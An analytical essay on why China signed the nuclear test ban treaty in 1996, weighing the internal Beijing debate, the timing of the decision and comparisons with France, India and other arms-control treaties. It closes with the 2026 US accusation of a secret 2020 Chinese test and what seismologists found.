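The usual reply is that economic development was Beijing's first priority. According to CISAC's study of the negotiations, China had steadily subordinated its military build-up to this goal. On this view, Chinese leaders were weighing a few more tests against the risk of worse relations with the countries China traded with and borrowed from, not $57 million a year against a better warhead. If the tests were no longer worth much, even a modest reduction in that risk could justify signing.

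This reply is plausible but hard to test, because a government can defend almost any concession as good for peace and growth. The missile firings near Taiwan show that China did not always put calm first. The reply also depends on how far the weapons programme had got, since the same modest gains might not have justified signing in 1990.

Interviews with Chinese officials do not settle the matter. Officials often told both Johnston and Lewis that China had been concerned about its image, but played down foreign pressure when asked directly whether it had mattered. Johnston thought they did not want to admit that outsiders could influence China. Lewis thinks it simpler to believe them, especially as they also gave other reasons for signing. But officials would have denied giving in to pressure whether they thought the treaty was good for China or were embarrassed about having given in.

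## Who argued for what in Beijing, and when the decision was made

The three explanations imply different things about what China's leaders believed. If they signed mainly for China's standing, they probably thought the treaty would weaken China's forces and accepted that. If they signed because the tests were done, they thought they were giving up little. If they signed for the gains, they thought China would gain more than it lost. The date of the decision also matters, because protests in 1995 cannot explain a decision the leaders made in 1993.

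China's weapons scientists thought a ban would put their country at a disadvantage. Nobody outside the leadership knows whether the leaders agreed. By October 1993 the leaders had probably decided in principle to join a treaty, and before China's last test they had committed the country to stop testing.

### The two sides

Gill and Medeiros reconstruct the debate from interviews and a few published papers. They put the army, the defence industry and above all the nuclear weapons laboratories on one side, along with the military commission that oversaw defence science, which had its own arms control division. The foreign ministry led the other side.

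The laboratories and the military argued that China was "not technically ready" to sign a test ban, though they did not oppose one in principle. The other nuclear powers had tested far more. The United States was spending heavily on ways to keep its warheads reliable without tests, and it might also build missile defences that could stop a small Chinese force. The scientists were responsible for ensuring that China could retaliate after an attack, and they doubted they could guarantee this without more tests.

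This was partly an argument about timing, and a government can meet the objection "not ready" by allowing more time. China's government did roughly that between 1993 and 1996.

The foreign ministry argued that holding out would put China's image as a responsible great power at risk and leave its diplomats less room for manoeuvre. It also expected that signing would show good faith under the NPT, secure calmer conditions for economic growth and encourage the United States and Russia to disarm further.

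According to Gill and Medeiros, the ministry convinced the leadership, which rejected the military's recommendation to continue testing. This does not settle which explanation is right, because the ministry had argued from both standing and gains. Gill and Medeiros add only that the leaders seem to have justified the decision by China's national interests, with no sign that they had adopted a more cooperative view of security.

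Some people took unexpected sides. Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, said in early 1996 that China would not sign unconditionally, and called the American demand for a ban on all nuclear explosions "unreasonable". Zou Yunhua, the colonel on the delegation in Geneva, worked for the defence science commission, yet in January 1994, as the talks opened, she published an article in a Chinese journal calling a test ban "an inevitable development". She did not necessarily welcome a ban, but her article suggests that at least part of the military establishment was already planning for one.

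Both camps were also represented in the delegation. Interviews Lewis conducted suggest that its military and foreign ministry members disagreed over on-site inspections. The ministry had no arms control department until 1997, so during the talks it probably relied on the other camp for much of its technical advice.

### What the weapons scientists said in June 1993

The best record of the laboratories' views before the decision is the notes from the meeting in Beijing, which the Natural Resources Defense Council circulated. About 25 Chinese experts met a small American delegation at the institute that did much of the theoretical work on China's warheads. Most of the Chinese experts came from the weapons complex, and others from the defence science commission and foreign policy institutes.

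Chen Xueyin, a senior weapons scientist, believed that countries seek nuclear weapons because they feel threatened. He thought the nuclear powers should therefore first promise not to use theirs, and that a test ban was less urgent and could come afterwards. One of the Americans asked whether China could stop testing by September 1996 if all the nuclear powers made such a promise, and Chen said it could. Another participant, Du Shuhua, gave much the same answer to a similar question, as a personal opinion.

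Liu Gongliang, from the host institute, preferred a gradual approach in which each nuclear power might carry out one or two tests a year for a time, or keep its tests below an agreed size, while the United States and Russia cut their arsenals. Liu also did not want the visitors to think China considered a ban impossible or wanted to test without limit.

The scientists anticipated some of the positions China took in Geneva. Du wanted the treaty to outlaw monitoring techniques that only some parties possessed, which is close to China's later objection to national technical means. But Du also said the ban should cover peaceful nuclear explosions, whereas China demanded an exemption for them once the talks began. One person's opinion is weak evidence, but it adds to the suspicion that China made this demand partly to gain time.

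The leadership met the scientists' immediate technical needs reasonably well but gave them much less of the other things they had wanted in 1993. The scientists got seven more tests, counting the one in October 1993, and a voting rule that made inspections harder to approve. They did not get a promise of no first use, a gradual transition or a ban on using foreign intelligence, and in June 1996 they also lost the option of testing until the treaty entered into force.

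The scientists had some reason to be frank, because their host, Hu Side, had asked that the discussion stay out of the newspapers. But the visitors had told him that American officials would receive a report, and they told the group that Washington was deciding that week how many more tests of its own to carry out. The scientists could hope to influence that policy, so they had a motive to make China's needs sound modest and to stress what the United States should do first.

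### Accounts from after the signing

Sun Xiangli, then a graduate student working on warhead verification, was at that meeting. Four years later, in *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy*, she compared how mature the nuclear powers' programmes were and how well each country had prepared for the end of testing. She concluded that the ban would constrain China more than the other four.

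Sun's paper also explains why China joined. Gill and Medeiros cite it both for the phrase "not technically ready" and for the benefits that the foreign ministry expected. A physicist from the weapons complex is therefore an important written source for both sides of the debate. Either the laboratories understood the ministry's case well, or the two camps were less sharply divided than they appear. Gill and Medeiros warn that the division was not tidy.

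Zou's 1998 study of the negotiations, published by CISAC, is a negotiator's account of her own side's work. She says that China was not entirely satisfied with the final text but considered it the best that two and a half years of talks could produce. She lists two issues on which China held firm late in the talks, the abuse of inspections and the rule that every state able to test must join, and China had won something on both. She does not list peaceful nuclear explosions, on which China had lost.

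By Lewis's count, Zou's study gives six reasons why China signed. One is China's image, and another is that China needed only limited testing to keep a minimum deterrent. The point about testing can be true even if Sun is right that the ban constrained China most, because a country can deter others without warheads as good as theirs.

The scientist Kulacki heard complaining about the superpowers' motives in 2002 was speaking at the institute that had hosted the Americans nine years earlier. He also denied that moral or environmental concerns had been behind the treaty. His audience already knew the programme, so he had less reason than Sun or Zou to make the decision sound sensible to foreigners, although Kulacki was in the room. His talk is good evidence that some in the laboratories still resented the treaty six years after China signed it, but weak evidence of what the leaders had thought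 in 1996.

The leaders made the decision, not any of these people. They may have accepted everything the laboratories said about the American lead and still thought that China's force was good enough. In 1986 they had approved the scientists' request to finish a smaller warhead before a ban came. By the mid-1990s the scientists had had several years of money and tests, so the leaders could reasonably discount a request for more.

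### Two readings of the timing

China may have decided in principle by October 1993 to join a treaty, after which its laboratories worked to a deadline, or its leaders may have kept the decision open until mid-1996. The table lists the main evidence, most of which Lewis collected.

| Date | What happened | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | China offers to take part in talks on a test ban and promises no more tests in the atmosphere | Whether it would accept any treaty |
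| July 1993 | China's foreign minister tells the US secretary of state that China would give "positive consideration" to a treaty by 1996 | Almost everything, since the phrase commits China to nothing |
| October 1993 | China publicly pledges to work for a treaty no later than 1996 | When its own tests would stop |
| February 1994 | A US State Department memorandum cites evidence that China plans to suspend testing in 1996 | What the evidence was, and who in Beijing had approved the plan |
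| October 1994 | A senior Chinese official says China has made a "political decision" not to test after signing | When China would sign |
| January 1996 | Wu Xueqian says China will not sign unconditionally | Whether he spoke for the leadership |
| June 1996 | China promises one more test and then a moratorium | Whether it would sign the text on offer |
| 12 July 1996 | President Jiang Zemin writes to President Clinton, hoping to settle the inspection dispute and sign that year | Whether China would sign without a concession |

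Lewis makes the best case for an early decision. In early 1994 Chinese officials indicated that "five or six" tests remained, and China then carried out six. That looks like a fixed programme with an end date, which the leadership had presumably approved. Chinese participants in the talks also told Lewis that they had instructions not to agree to a treaty before 1996. According to press reports at the time, Chinese officials privately told Lynn Davis, an American under secretary of state, that they would be ready to sign by 1996.

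The laboratories behaved as if they had a deadline. China usually tested in late spring or autumn, and Gill and Medeiros point out that the tests of August 1995 and July 1996 were the only ones it ever held in July or August. Lewis cites a report that China set off two devices at once in June 1996. A defence magazine had reported in 1995 that China planned three tests for 1996, so the scientists may have combined two of them to finish in time.

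The leaders' 1993 decision may have been fairly modest, though. *Toward a nuclear-weapon-free world*, a Chinese author's discussion of disarmament, describes a letter that China sent the UN secretary-general after its test that October, promising to stop testing once a treaty "is concluded and comes into effect". The author thought that whether China went on testing would depend on how its government balanced different national interests. Gill and Medeiros suggest that the leaders may have expected to go on testing after 1996, either until the treaty took effect or under an exemption for peaceful explosions. Agreeing to that would have been much easier than agreeing to stop in 1996.

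Chinese officials also gave different accounts of when testing would end. In October 1993 and August 1995 they said it would end when the treaty entered into force, but between those dates the senior official who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said it would end when the treaty was signed. He also called the 1996 target "an artificial date", meant to show political will. If the leaders had settled every detail in 1993, their officials would probably have been more consistent.

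The view that the decision stayed open has some support from people who followed the talks. Michael Swaine and Alastair Iain Johnston wrote that outside observers sensed little strong support in China for the treaty until late summer 1996. But those observers may have known too little to judge, since Lewis learned that even the American delegation in Geneva apparently never received the information in the February 1994 memorandum.

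Gill and Medeiros heard that Sha Zukang was especially active in putting the foreign ministry's case to the military leadership. In *US can untie the nuclear knot* (2014), Sha recalls that Jiang made him ambassador in Geneva in early spring 1995. If he did most of this lobbying as ambassador, the military still needed persuading more than a year after the October 1993 pledge. But he may have started earlier, in another post.

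Wu's remark in January 1996 is weaker evidence. He was vice-chairman of an advisory body and no longer ran foreign policy. A government that intends to sign but wants better terms will also say that it won't sign unconditionally.

China also had not accepted the treaty's text when it stopped testing. Poole (1996) reported in *China's last explosion ends nuclear tests* that on the day of the last test, negotiators were still looking for wording that China and India would accept. Lewis asked Chinese participants whether China would have signed without the later change to the inspection vote, and they gave different answers.

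The two readings conflict less if joining a treaty, ending the tests and accepting a particular text are treated as separate decisions. By October 1993, China had probably decided to join some treaty if it could get tolerable terms. By early 1994, it seems to have planned to finish its test series in 1996, but it did not publicly set the date of the halt until June 1996. It accepted the final text in August.

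The leaders decided before testing ended, since both the June promise and Jiang's letter to Clinton came before the last test.

### What the dates mean for the three explanations

If China made its decision by October 1993, several possible causes came too late to explain it. Japan had not yet frozen its grants, and William Perry had not yet offered to discuss simulation technology. France had not yet resumed testing, so China had not faced the anger that followed.

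The standing explanation could still be right if China decided early, provided its leaders foresaw the pressure. They plausibly did, given the foreign appeals before the October 1993 test and the scientists' own warning in 1986. But this makes the explanation harder to test, because it requires evidence of what the leaders expected. If the decision came early, the protests of 1995 and 1996 could have kept China to its plan without being the reason for it.

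The explanation that China signed because it had finished its tests also has to change, because in 1993 the scientists were still unsure they could finish in time. The leaders must have thought that three more years would produce good enough warheads, or that China could manage with whatever it had by then.

An early decision would fit best with the more general benefits as China's motives. In 1993 China already wanted calm surroundings for economic growth and had reason to want limits on India and the two largest nuclear powers.

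A late decision would most strongly support the explanation that China signed to protect its international standing, because by then it was the only country still testing. But it would also fit the other explanations, since by the summer of 1996 the laboratories were finishing their test series and Japan's next loan programme had stalled. India's refusal to sign came after China had promised to stop testing, so it cannot explain the promise.

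Foreign pressure probably had its largest effect on the date of the halt. Nothing in the negotiations obliged China to stop testing before the treaty took effect, and stopping early was a loss for the laboratories, but Japan and other critics had been asking for an early halt. The concession was easier because the test series was nearly finished, but China could have completed the series without making any commitment about future tests.

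### Which documents would settle it

The evidence for this account is thin. Gill and Medeiros did some of their interviews in 1997, after the ministry had won the argument. Sun and Zou both published their papers at Stanford for American readers, and both worked for institutions with a stake in how the decision looked. Zhang used Chinese-language sources mainly to trace the tests and the warheads. The Chinese government has not released the records of the leaders' discussions.

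The most useful document would be whatever the leadership approved before the October 1993 pledge. If it set a date for the last test, the early reading would be right. If it mentioned only a later treaty, the pledge was weaker than it looked. The laboratories' assessment of what China would lose under the ban, along with any comments from the leaders, would show whether the leaders believed they were weakening China. The paper that recommended an immediate moratorium in 1996 would also help, because it presumably explained why China should not wait until the treaty took effect.

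The delegation's instructions would show which demands it could drop, and when. If the instructions allowed it from the start to drop its demand for peaceful nuclear explosions, for example, that demand was a bargaining chip.

Some of the relevant papers are in Washington. The United States has released the February 1994 memorandum but not the evidence behind it. The American record of the talks with Davis would show how firmly Chinese officials had committed themselves by then. The full exchange of letters between Clinton and Jiang in June and July 1996 might show whether China's signature still depended on the inspection vote.

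## Other states and other treaties under similar pressure

The records that would show why China's leaders signed are still closed, but comparison with other cases can test part of the argument. If foreign disapproval could make a government give up nuclear tests it wanted, it should have stopped France and India, which both faced it while the treaty was being negotiated. It should also have changed China's policy on other weapons. In most of these cases, disapproval affected the timing or scale of what a government did, but not the basic decision.

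### France tested, then signed

On 13 June 1995 Jacques Chirac, who had been president of France for less than a month, ended a three-year moratorium on nuclear testing and announced up to eight tests in the South Pacific. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that he wanted to finish them in time for France to sign the test ban, as it had promised. Since France already intended to sign when protests against the tests began, the protests cannot explain its signature.

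The protests against France's tests were much bigger than anything China faced. Johnson describes demonstrations in Australia, Germany, Japan, New Zealand and Sweden, a fire at a French mission in Australia, and boycotts of French goods in several parts of the world. French commandos boarded a Greenpeace ship near the test site, and pictures of the boarding were seen around the world. French wine producers complained on the radio about the damage to their trade. By contrast, when China tested in May 1995, during a UN disarmament meeting, delegates offered what Johnson calls "ritualistic expressions of regret", and only a few governments openly condemned the test.

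France still carried out six tests in under five months. China took just over two years to carry out its last six.

Chirac dropped two of the planned tests and ended the series four months early. Dejevsky, in *France detonates fourth nuclear explosion*, reported that the cut came after protests around the world. According to The Irish Times' *Relived Chirac says French N tests are over*, Chirac said on television that he was "not unmoved" by public opinion, but that he had done his duty to give France the means to defend itself. Dejevsky (1996) wrote in *France calls a halt to nuclear test programme* that Chirac was ready to sign the treaty now that the "safety and reliability" of the French deterrent was assured. If French scientists had what they needed after six tests, Chirac gave up nothing by cancelling the last two.

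The protests may have affected the treaty more than the tests. Johnson thinks public anger brought on the crisis that led France to accept a ban with no threshold in August 1995, but gives more credit to the campaigners and scientists who had been arguing against a threshold for months. France also needed a threshold less by then, because it was about to run a last series of full-size tests.

French leaders had not expected so much trouble. Strategic analysts quoted in The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Test Costs Dwarfed Benefits* thought the political damage had almost certainly outweighed the military gain. Chirac knew about the damage by the time of the first explosion in September and still ordered five more, although France might not have started testing if it had foreseen the reaction.

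### India refused, then tested

India was the first country to call for a halt to nuclear testing, in 1954, and it supported the start of the treaty talks. The study *Coercive Engagement* argues that China's own words trapped it into signing. If words can do that, India should have been one of the easiest governments to trap. India avoided signing by raising its demands. From January 1996 it wanted the treaty tied to a timetable for eliminating all nuclear weapons, which the nuclear powers were certain to reject. Johnson reads this as a way for India to hold the moral high ground while it prepared to refuse.

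India had tested only once, in 1974, and some of its scientists wanted to test again. Ghose (2015), who was India's chief negotiator, recalls in *India and the CTBT negotiations* that scientists and defence officials feared the treaty would "trap" India by closing off its option to test. She also cites a report that a 1994 committee of former heads of the country's Atomic Energy Commission advised the government to approve tests or at least keep the option open.

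In late 1995 American intelligence noticed what looked like test preparations at Pokhran, India's test site. India denied planning a test. According to Ghose, American representatives warned of dire consequences if it went ahead, and Johnson says Prime Minister Narasimha Rao then seems to have called off the preparations. If India was about to test, foreign pressure delayed it by more than two years, a bigger effect than the protests had on France. But that pressure included American threats of consequences, not just disapproval.

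Other governments may have pressed India less to sign the treaty than to refrain from testing. Pakistan's ambassador in Geneva later complained that foreign governments had told India in high-level letters that it could stay out of the treaty as long as it did not block it. He was speaking three days after India's first tests of 1998 and had good reason to portray other countries as soft on India. There was also some talk of a reward. At the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996), a journalist asked about reports that other governments would help with India's security concerns. One Indian diplomat said he had seen a statement to that effect by President Clinton. Ghose replied that eliminating nuclear weapons would protect India best.

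India carried out five nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998. Two weeks later the new prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, told parliament that protecting the nuclear option had been the "primary reason" for refusing the treaty in 1996. Disarmament Diplomacy's *India Nuclear Tests, 11 & 13 May* (1998) reprints the speech. Vajpayee was defending his own tests, though, and his party had not been in power when India refused. Ghose gives more weight to the lack of any serious promise of disarmament. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since a government that expects its rivals to keep their weapons will want to keep its own nuclear option.

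After the tests India became much more flexible about the treaty. The Embassy of India's *India conducts nuclear tests* (1998) said that the series was complete and had produced data for computer simulation, and that India would consider accepting some of the treaty's obligations. Vajpayee declared a moratorium on testing. India also had a new reason to sound cooperative, because the United States had imposed economic and military sanctions (Congressional Research Service, *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*). In December the government told the Rajya Sabha (1998), the upper house of parliament, that it was still committed to making the moratorium legally binding.

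India, like China and France, was willing to stop testing once it had done the tests it most wanted, but it has never signed the treaty.

India may have refused to sign partly because the treaty did less for its status than for China's. India could never become one of the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, and Johnson thinks it saw the test ban as another part of a system built to exclude it. Refusing was also popular at home, in an election year. Concern for status can therefore lead a government to reject a treaty as well as to sign one, depending on whose approval it wants and what the treaty implies about its rank.

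### Sha Zukang and the NPT conference of 1995

The NPT required its members to decide, 25 years after it took effect, how long it should continue. They met in New York in April and May 1995. In the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016), Sha described what happened inside the Chinese delegation and said he had never spoken about it before.

Sha says everyone in Beijing wanted to extend the treaty, but they disagreed about whether to extend it for 25 years, for several 25-year periods, or indefinitely. The other four nuclear-weapon states wanted a permanent treaty and pressed China hard to agree. Sha had worked towards a permanent treaty with American officials for almost three years and assumed his government would support it. When he reached New York, he learned that Beijing had just decided to strongly support 25 years instead. Those who favoured the shorter term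 had argued that a permanent treaty would let the five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons forever. They also said that rich countries had not kept their promise to help others with civilian nuclear energy.

The foreign minister, Qian Qichen, headed the delegation but stayed for only one day, which left Sha in charge. Sha set out to reverse the decision. He had noticed that many of the countries sponsoring a permanent extension were small, poor and on excellent terms with China. China saw itself as a developing country and avoided working against the wishes of the others, so he argued that opposing most of them would be "politically wrong". He also warned that other governments would take a 25-year term to mean that they could start preparing now and build bombs legally in 2020. Finally, he calculated that the outcome was in effect already decided, since an extension needed a simple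 majority of the treaty's 178 members and more than 90 had already sponsored the motion.

Beijing changed its position again and supported a permanent extension. Sha then presented the same calculations to Ali Alatas, the Indonesian foreign minister, who spoke for the non-aligned countries and wanted a limited term. Sha told Alatas that he could not change the result but could still ask for something in return. The final package included a promise to finish negotiating the test ban no later than 1996.

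This is one man's memory of events 21 years earlier, and he casts himself as the hero. He also dates China's accession to the NPT to 1993, a year too late. But he had no obvious reason to invent a late reversal that makes his own government look disorganised.

If Sha is right, the other four nuclear powers had pressed China for months without success, and the views of developing countries helped to change the decision within days. That is good evidence that those views counted inside the Chinese government, but weaker evidence that they could override China's interests, because a permanent NPT suited China by keeping most of its neighbours from acquiring nuclear weapons. Either of Sha's other two arguments, the danger of new nuclear states and the futility of voting against a majority, might have been enough to change the decision.

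China gave up less on testing. Its military planners had scheduled a test for early May, which could have fallen during the conference. Johnson reports that diplomats from the other nuclear powers claimed credit for getting China to wait. The conference extended the treaty on 11 May, with a call for "utmost restraint" on testing, and China tested on 15 May.

### Chemical weapons and landmines

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production and possession of chemical weapons and opens civilian chemical plants to inspection. China signed it in January 1993, as soon as it opened for signature, and ratified it in April 1997, days before it took effect. The convention was a burden for China, which had a large chemical industry and disliked foreign inspectors. But China had good reasons to join even if nobody had criticised it for staying out. The United States, Russia and India had signed,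 and the convention restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. It also obliged Japan to destroy the chemical weapons that its army had abandoned in China by 1945.

China resisted similar pressure over landmines. In the spring of 1996, while its diplomats were negotiating the test ban in Geneva, governments were revising an older landmine agreement by consensus. The Institute for Policy Studies, a campaigning research group, blames China and India for using the consensus rule to leave the new text with almost no real effect. Campaigners then gave up on consensus. Canada invited countries that already wanted a ban to write their own treaty, which they signed in Ottawa in December 1997.

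China took no part in those talks and has never joined the treaty. According to The Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* (2022), China says it agrees with the treaty's goals but needs mines for national defence. It prefers the 1996 agreement, which Hu praised in *Statement of H.E. Ambassador Hu Xiaodi, Head of the Chinese Delegation* (2005) for balancing humanitarian concerns with "legitimate military need".

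China did respond to the criticism with smaller steps. It stopped exporting mines that did not meet the 1996 standards, and since 1997 it has made only mines designed to destroy or deactivate themselves. It has helped other countries clear mines. Since 2005 it has voted every year for a UN resolution urging all countries to join the Ottawa treaty. In 2014 Chinese officials told the Monitor that mines no longer had a prominent place in the country's defence doctrine. By then, joining would presumably have meant giving up fairly little, but China still has not joined.

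China stayed out of the Ottawa treaty, as did the United States, Russia and India. Unlike the test ban, the Ottawa treaty could also take effect without China. A country attracts less blame for staying out of a treaty that works without it than for blocking a treaty for everyone.

European countries have found the landmine ban hard to keep for a similar reason. Poland, Finland, Ukraine and the three Baltic states began to withdraw in 2025, according to Garbino and Anctil Avoine's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?*. All six border Russia, which never joined the ban.

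### Bomb material and the 2017 prohibition treaty

The five nuclear-weapon states had planned to follow the test ban with a treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Sha says they saw the two as linked, because the test ban would stop them improving their weapons and the second treaty would stop them making material for more. For China, the second treaty would have frozen a large American and Russian lead in material, just as the test ban froze one in test data.

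Negotiators have never written that treaty. For several years China insisted on parallel talks about weapons in space, and since 2009 Pakistan has been the main obstacle. China says it supports the idea. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have all announced that they no longer produce such material for weapons. China is the only one of the five that has not, although outside experts think it stopped around 1990. It was in a similar position over testing in early 1996, but the pressure over production has been far weaker. Production does not create seismic waves that other countries can detect, no treaty has been waiting for China's signature, and Pakistan has taken most of the blame for the deadlock.

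In July 2017, 122 countries, most of them developing, voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. China had abstained in the UN vote that launched the talks, while the other four nuclear-weapon states voted against. All five stayed away from the talks, and in October 2018 they said together that they would not sign. China's abstention was a small courtesy to the majority, rather like its votes on landmines.

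According to Sha, China did not want to oppose most of the developing world in 1995. The same reason applied to the treaties banning landmines in 1997 and nuclear weapons in 2017, but China joined neither. The main difference is that in 1995 the other nuclear powers sided with the majority.

### What separates the acceptances from the refusals

The entries for pressure and cost in this table are rough judgements, and someone else might reasonably change a few of them.

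| Case | Pressure | Cost of accepting | Did rivals accept? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, test ban | Very strong, with boycotts | Low after the last tests | Yes | Tested six times, then signed |
| India, test ban | Strong | High, after only one test | China did, Pakistan did not | Refused, tested in 1998 |
| China, test ban | Strong | High in 1994, lower by July 1996 | United States and Russia did, India did not | Tested until July 1996, then signed |
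| China, NPT extension | Strong | Low | United States and Russia did, India was outside | Supported it after a late reversal |
| China, chemical weapons | Moderate | Moderate | Yes | Signed in 1993, ratified in 1997 |
| China, landmines | Strong | Moderate, then lower | No | Stayed out, but limited exports and production |
| China, bomb material | Weak | High | Other four declared a halt, India did not | No treaty and no declared halt |
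| China, 2017 prohibition | Moderate | Very high | No | Stayed out |

How much each government would have lost by agreeing predicts the outcomes better than the strength of the pressure on it. France faced the most pressure and finished its tests anyway, and China resisted strong criticism over landmines. None of the three governments gave up something it still considered essential, although China's refusal on landmines after 2014 is hard to explain only by what it would have lost.

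China accepted all three treaties in the table that both the United States and Russia had accepted, and neither of the two that both refused. This could mean that China wants its rivals to accept the same limits, or that it wants to avoid being the only great power outside a treaty, since Johnston's theory predicts that isolation will hurt. These cases can't separate the two motives, but they do count against the idea that the opinion of developing countries is enough by itself to make China join.

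Eight cases, six of them Chinese, cannot support much more than this. They are also not independent, since the NPT extension and the test ban were part of one bargain and Sha handled both. China's acceptances all date from 1993 to 1996, which Sha calls a golden age for arms control, so the period might explain them, not the treaties. The landmine dispute makes that less likely, because China was resisting limits on mines in the same months that it was giving way on nuclear tests.

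A harder test of whether disapproval influences China would be a treaty that the United States and Russia had accepted, that most countries wanted, and that would have denied China a weapon it still needed. None of the other treaties fits that description. The closest match is the test ban itself in the first half of 1996, when China kept testing nuclear weapons.

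## Whether the limit has held since 1996

As far as anyone can tell, China has not carried out a full-scale nuclear test since July 1996. But it has never ratified the treaty, and it has roughly tripled its arsenal since 2019, which the treaty allows. The United States says China secretly carried out a small test in June 2020. China denies this, and independent seismologists can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

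If China signed for the sake of its international standing, we would expect it to have kept seeking credit for its restraint. If it signed because it had finished its tests, or for what it gained in return, we would expect it to comply only until its weapons designers need more tests or those gains run out. In that case, China mostly postponed a decision about further testing rather than accepting a limit.

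### Why China has not ratified

The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when approval needed a two-thirds majority. According to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German foreign policy institute SWP, the objections included concerns about the safety and reliability of American warheads and the difficulty of verifying a ban in China and Russia.

Less than two weeks later Sha Zukang, by then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, promised that China would ratify anyway. "It is only a matter of time," he said in an interview reported in The Independent's *Chinese negotiator* (1999). He gave no date, and China still has not ratified the test ban thirty years after signing it. He said that American approval would "facilitate" China's, and promised that China would not test in the meantime. He also accused the United States of signalling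 that it would sign treaties and then not ratify them.

China's official position has hardly changed. *Holding the line* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper China Daily, says China supports the treaty's entry into force and has "advanced domestic preparations for implementation".

Sha's word "facilitate" is probably the best clue to why China has not ratified the treaty. China seems to be waiting for the United States to ratify first. If both ratified, India and several others could still keep the treaty from taking effect, but China would have given up its own power to block it, and with that something to trade.

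China did not ratify the treaty in late 1999, which counts against the view that it cares above all about its standing. It would have given up very little by ratifying, because the treaty could not take effect without the United States. Ratifying would also have won praise from the states without nuclear weapons and embarrassed Washington, which had just rejected a treaty it had championed. China's leaders evidently cared less about the good opinion of those states than about avoiding a commitment the Americans had not made.

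Russia had ratified the treaty, but in November 2023 President Putin signed a law withdrawing the ratification, leaving none of the three biggest nuclear powers as a full party. Rusten (2026) notes in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* that Russian officials spoke of a need to "maintain parity" with the United States and promised not to test unless the Americans did.

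Altogether, 187 states have signed the treaty and 178 have ratified it. Nine of the 44 Annex 2 states are not among those 178. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

The United States has recently made it easier for China to look like a supporter of the test ban. In October 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 168 to 1 for its annual resolution in favour of the treaty. The United States cast the only vote against, explaining that it was not currently pursuing ratification. China has not ratified the treaty either, but it voted for the resolution, which urged holdouts to ratify.

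China has not ratified the treaty, but it still may not test, because its signature obliges it not to undermine the treaty. In 2016 the five nuclear-weapon states, including China, said jointly that a nuclear test explosion would "defeat the object or purpose of the treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026).

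### What the United States says happened in 2020

American officials first raised doubts publicly in August 2019, when a State Department report said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". The report did not call this a violation. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, made the direct accusation on 6 February 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals had expired the day before.

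DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and was preparing for others with yields "in the hundreds of tons". He added that the Chinese military had muffled the seismic signals because it knew the tests broke China's commitments. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first time the United States directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory.

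DiNanno offered no evidence in the speech. Eleven days later his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a station in eastern Kazakhstan, part of the treaty's monitoring network, had recorded an event of about magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time on the day of the alleged test. Yeaw called the event a "yield-producing" nuclear test, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). In Geneva on 23 February he was a little more cautious. He called it a "probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, and said the signals did not look like mining, according to Newsday.

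The 2020 event was tiny next to China's declared tests. Dengler (2026), in *Not My Fault*, gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the Chinese tests of 1990 to 1996. Each step in magnitude means ten times as much ground motion, so the 2020 event shook the ground about 1/140 as much as the weakest of those tests.

Weitz, in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*, gives its force as equivalent to about five tons of conventional explosive, while SWP attributes a figure of ten tons to the State Department. If China muffled the explosion, the true yield would have been much larger, and SWP thinks it could have been in the hundreds of tons. SWP treats a yield that high as strong evidence of a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments are smaller, but this reasoning is circular because the high figure already assumes that China hid an explosion.

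Satellite images have not helped much. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, found no conclusive evidence for or against a test. Other analysts have documented new roads, tunnels and explosives stores at Lop Nor between 2020 and 2024. China could use these for nuclear tests, but also for experiments the treaty permits. The United States and Russia have also been building at their test sites.

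The US government may have intelligence it has not published, and Weitz mentions intercepted communications and human sources as possibilities. According to ExchangeMonitor's *US intelligence* (2026), which relays a CNN report, people familiar with American assessments link the alleged test to China's pursuit of "peer status" with the United States and Russia. Unpublished intelligence would explain why American officials sound more confident than the seismic record seems to justify, but nobody outside the government can check it.

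### What the seismologists found

On the day of the accusation, Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's monitoring organisation, said that the network had detected nothing on 22 June 2020 that looked like a nuclear test explosion, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). In a second statement, after Yeaw gave the exact time, Floyd (2026) added that the network had recorded "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart". Both were far smaller than the explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more that the network can identify as consistent with a nuclear test. The data alone could not show what had caused the two events.

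The 500-tonne figure is higher than the 90 tons that the National Research Council calculated for favourable rock. This may be partly because the council was asking when the stations would detect an explosion, which is easier than identifying it.

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal from the Lop Nor region at the same time. The signal's compressional waves, which push and pull the ground along their path, were strong relative to its shear waves, which move the ground sideways. Explosions often look like this, but NORSAR cautioned that natural earthquakes can too, especially when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR concluded, in words Liang quotes, that it "cannot confirm or refute" the allegation.

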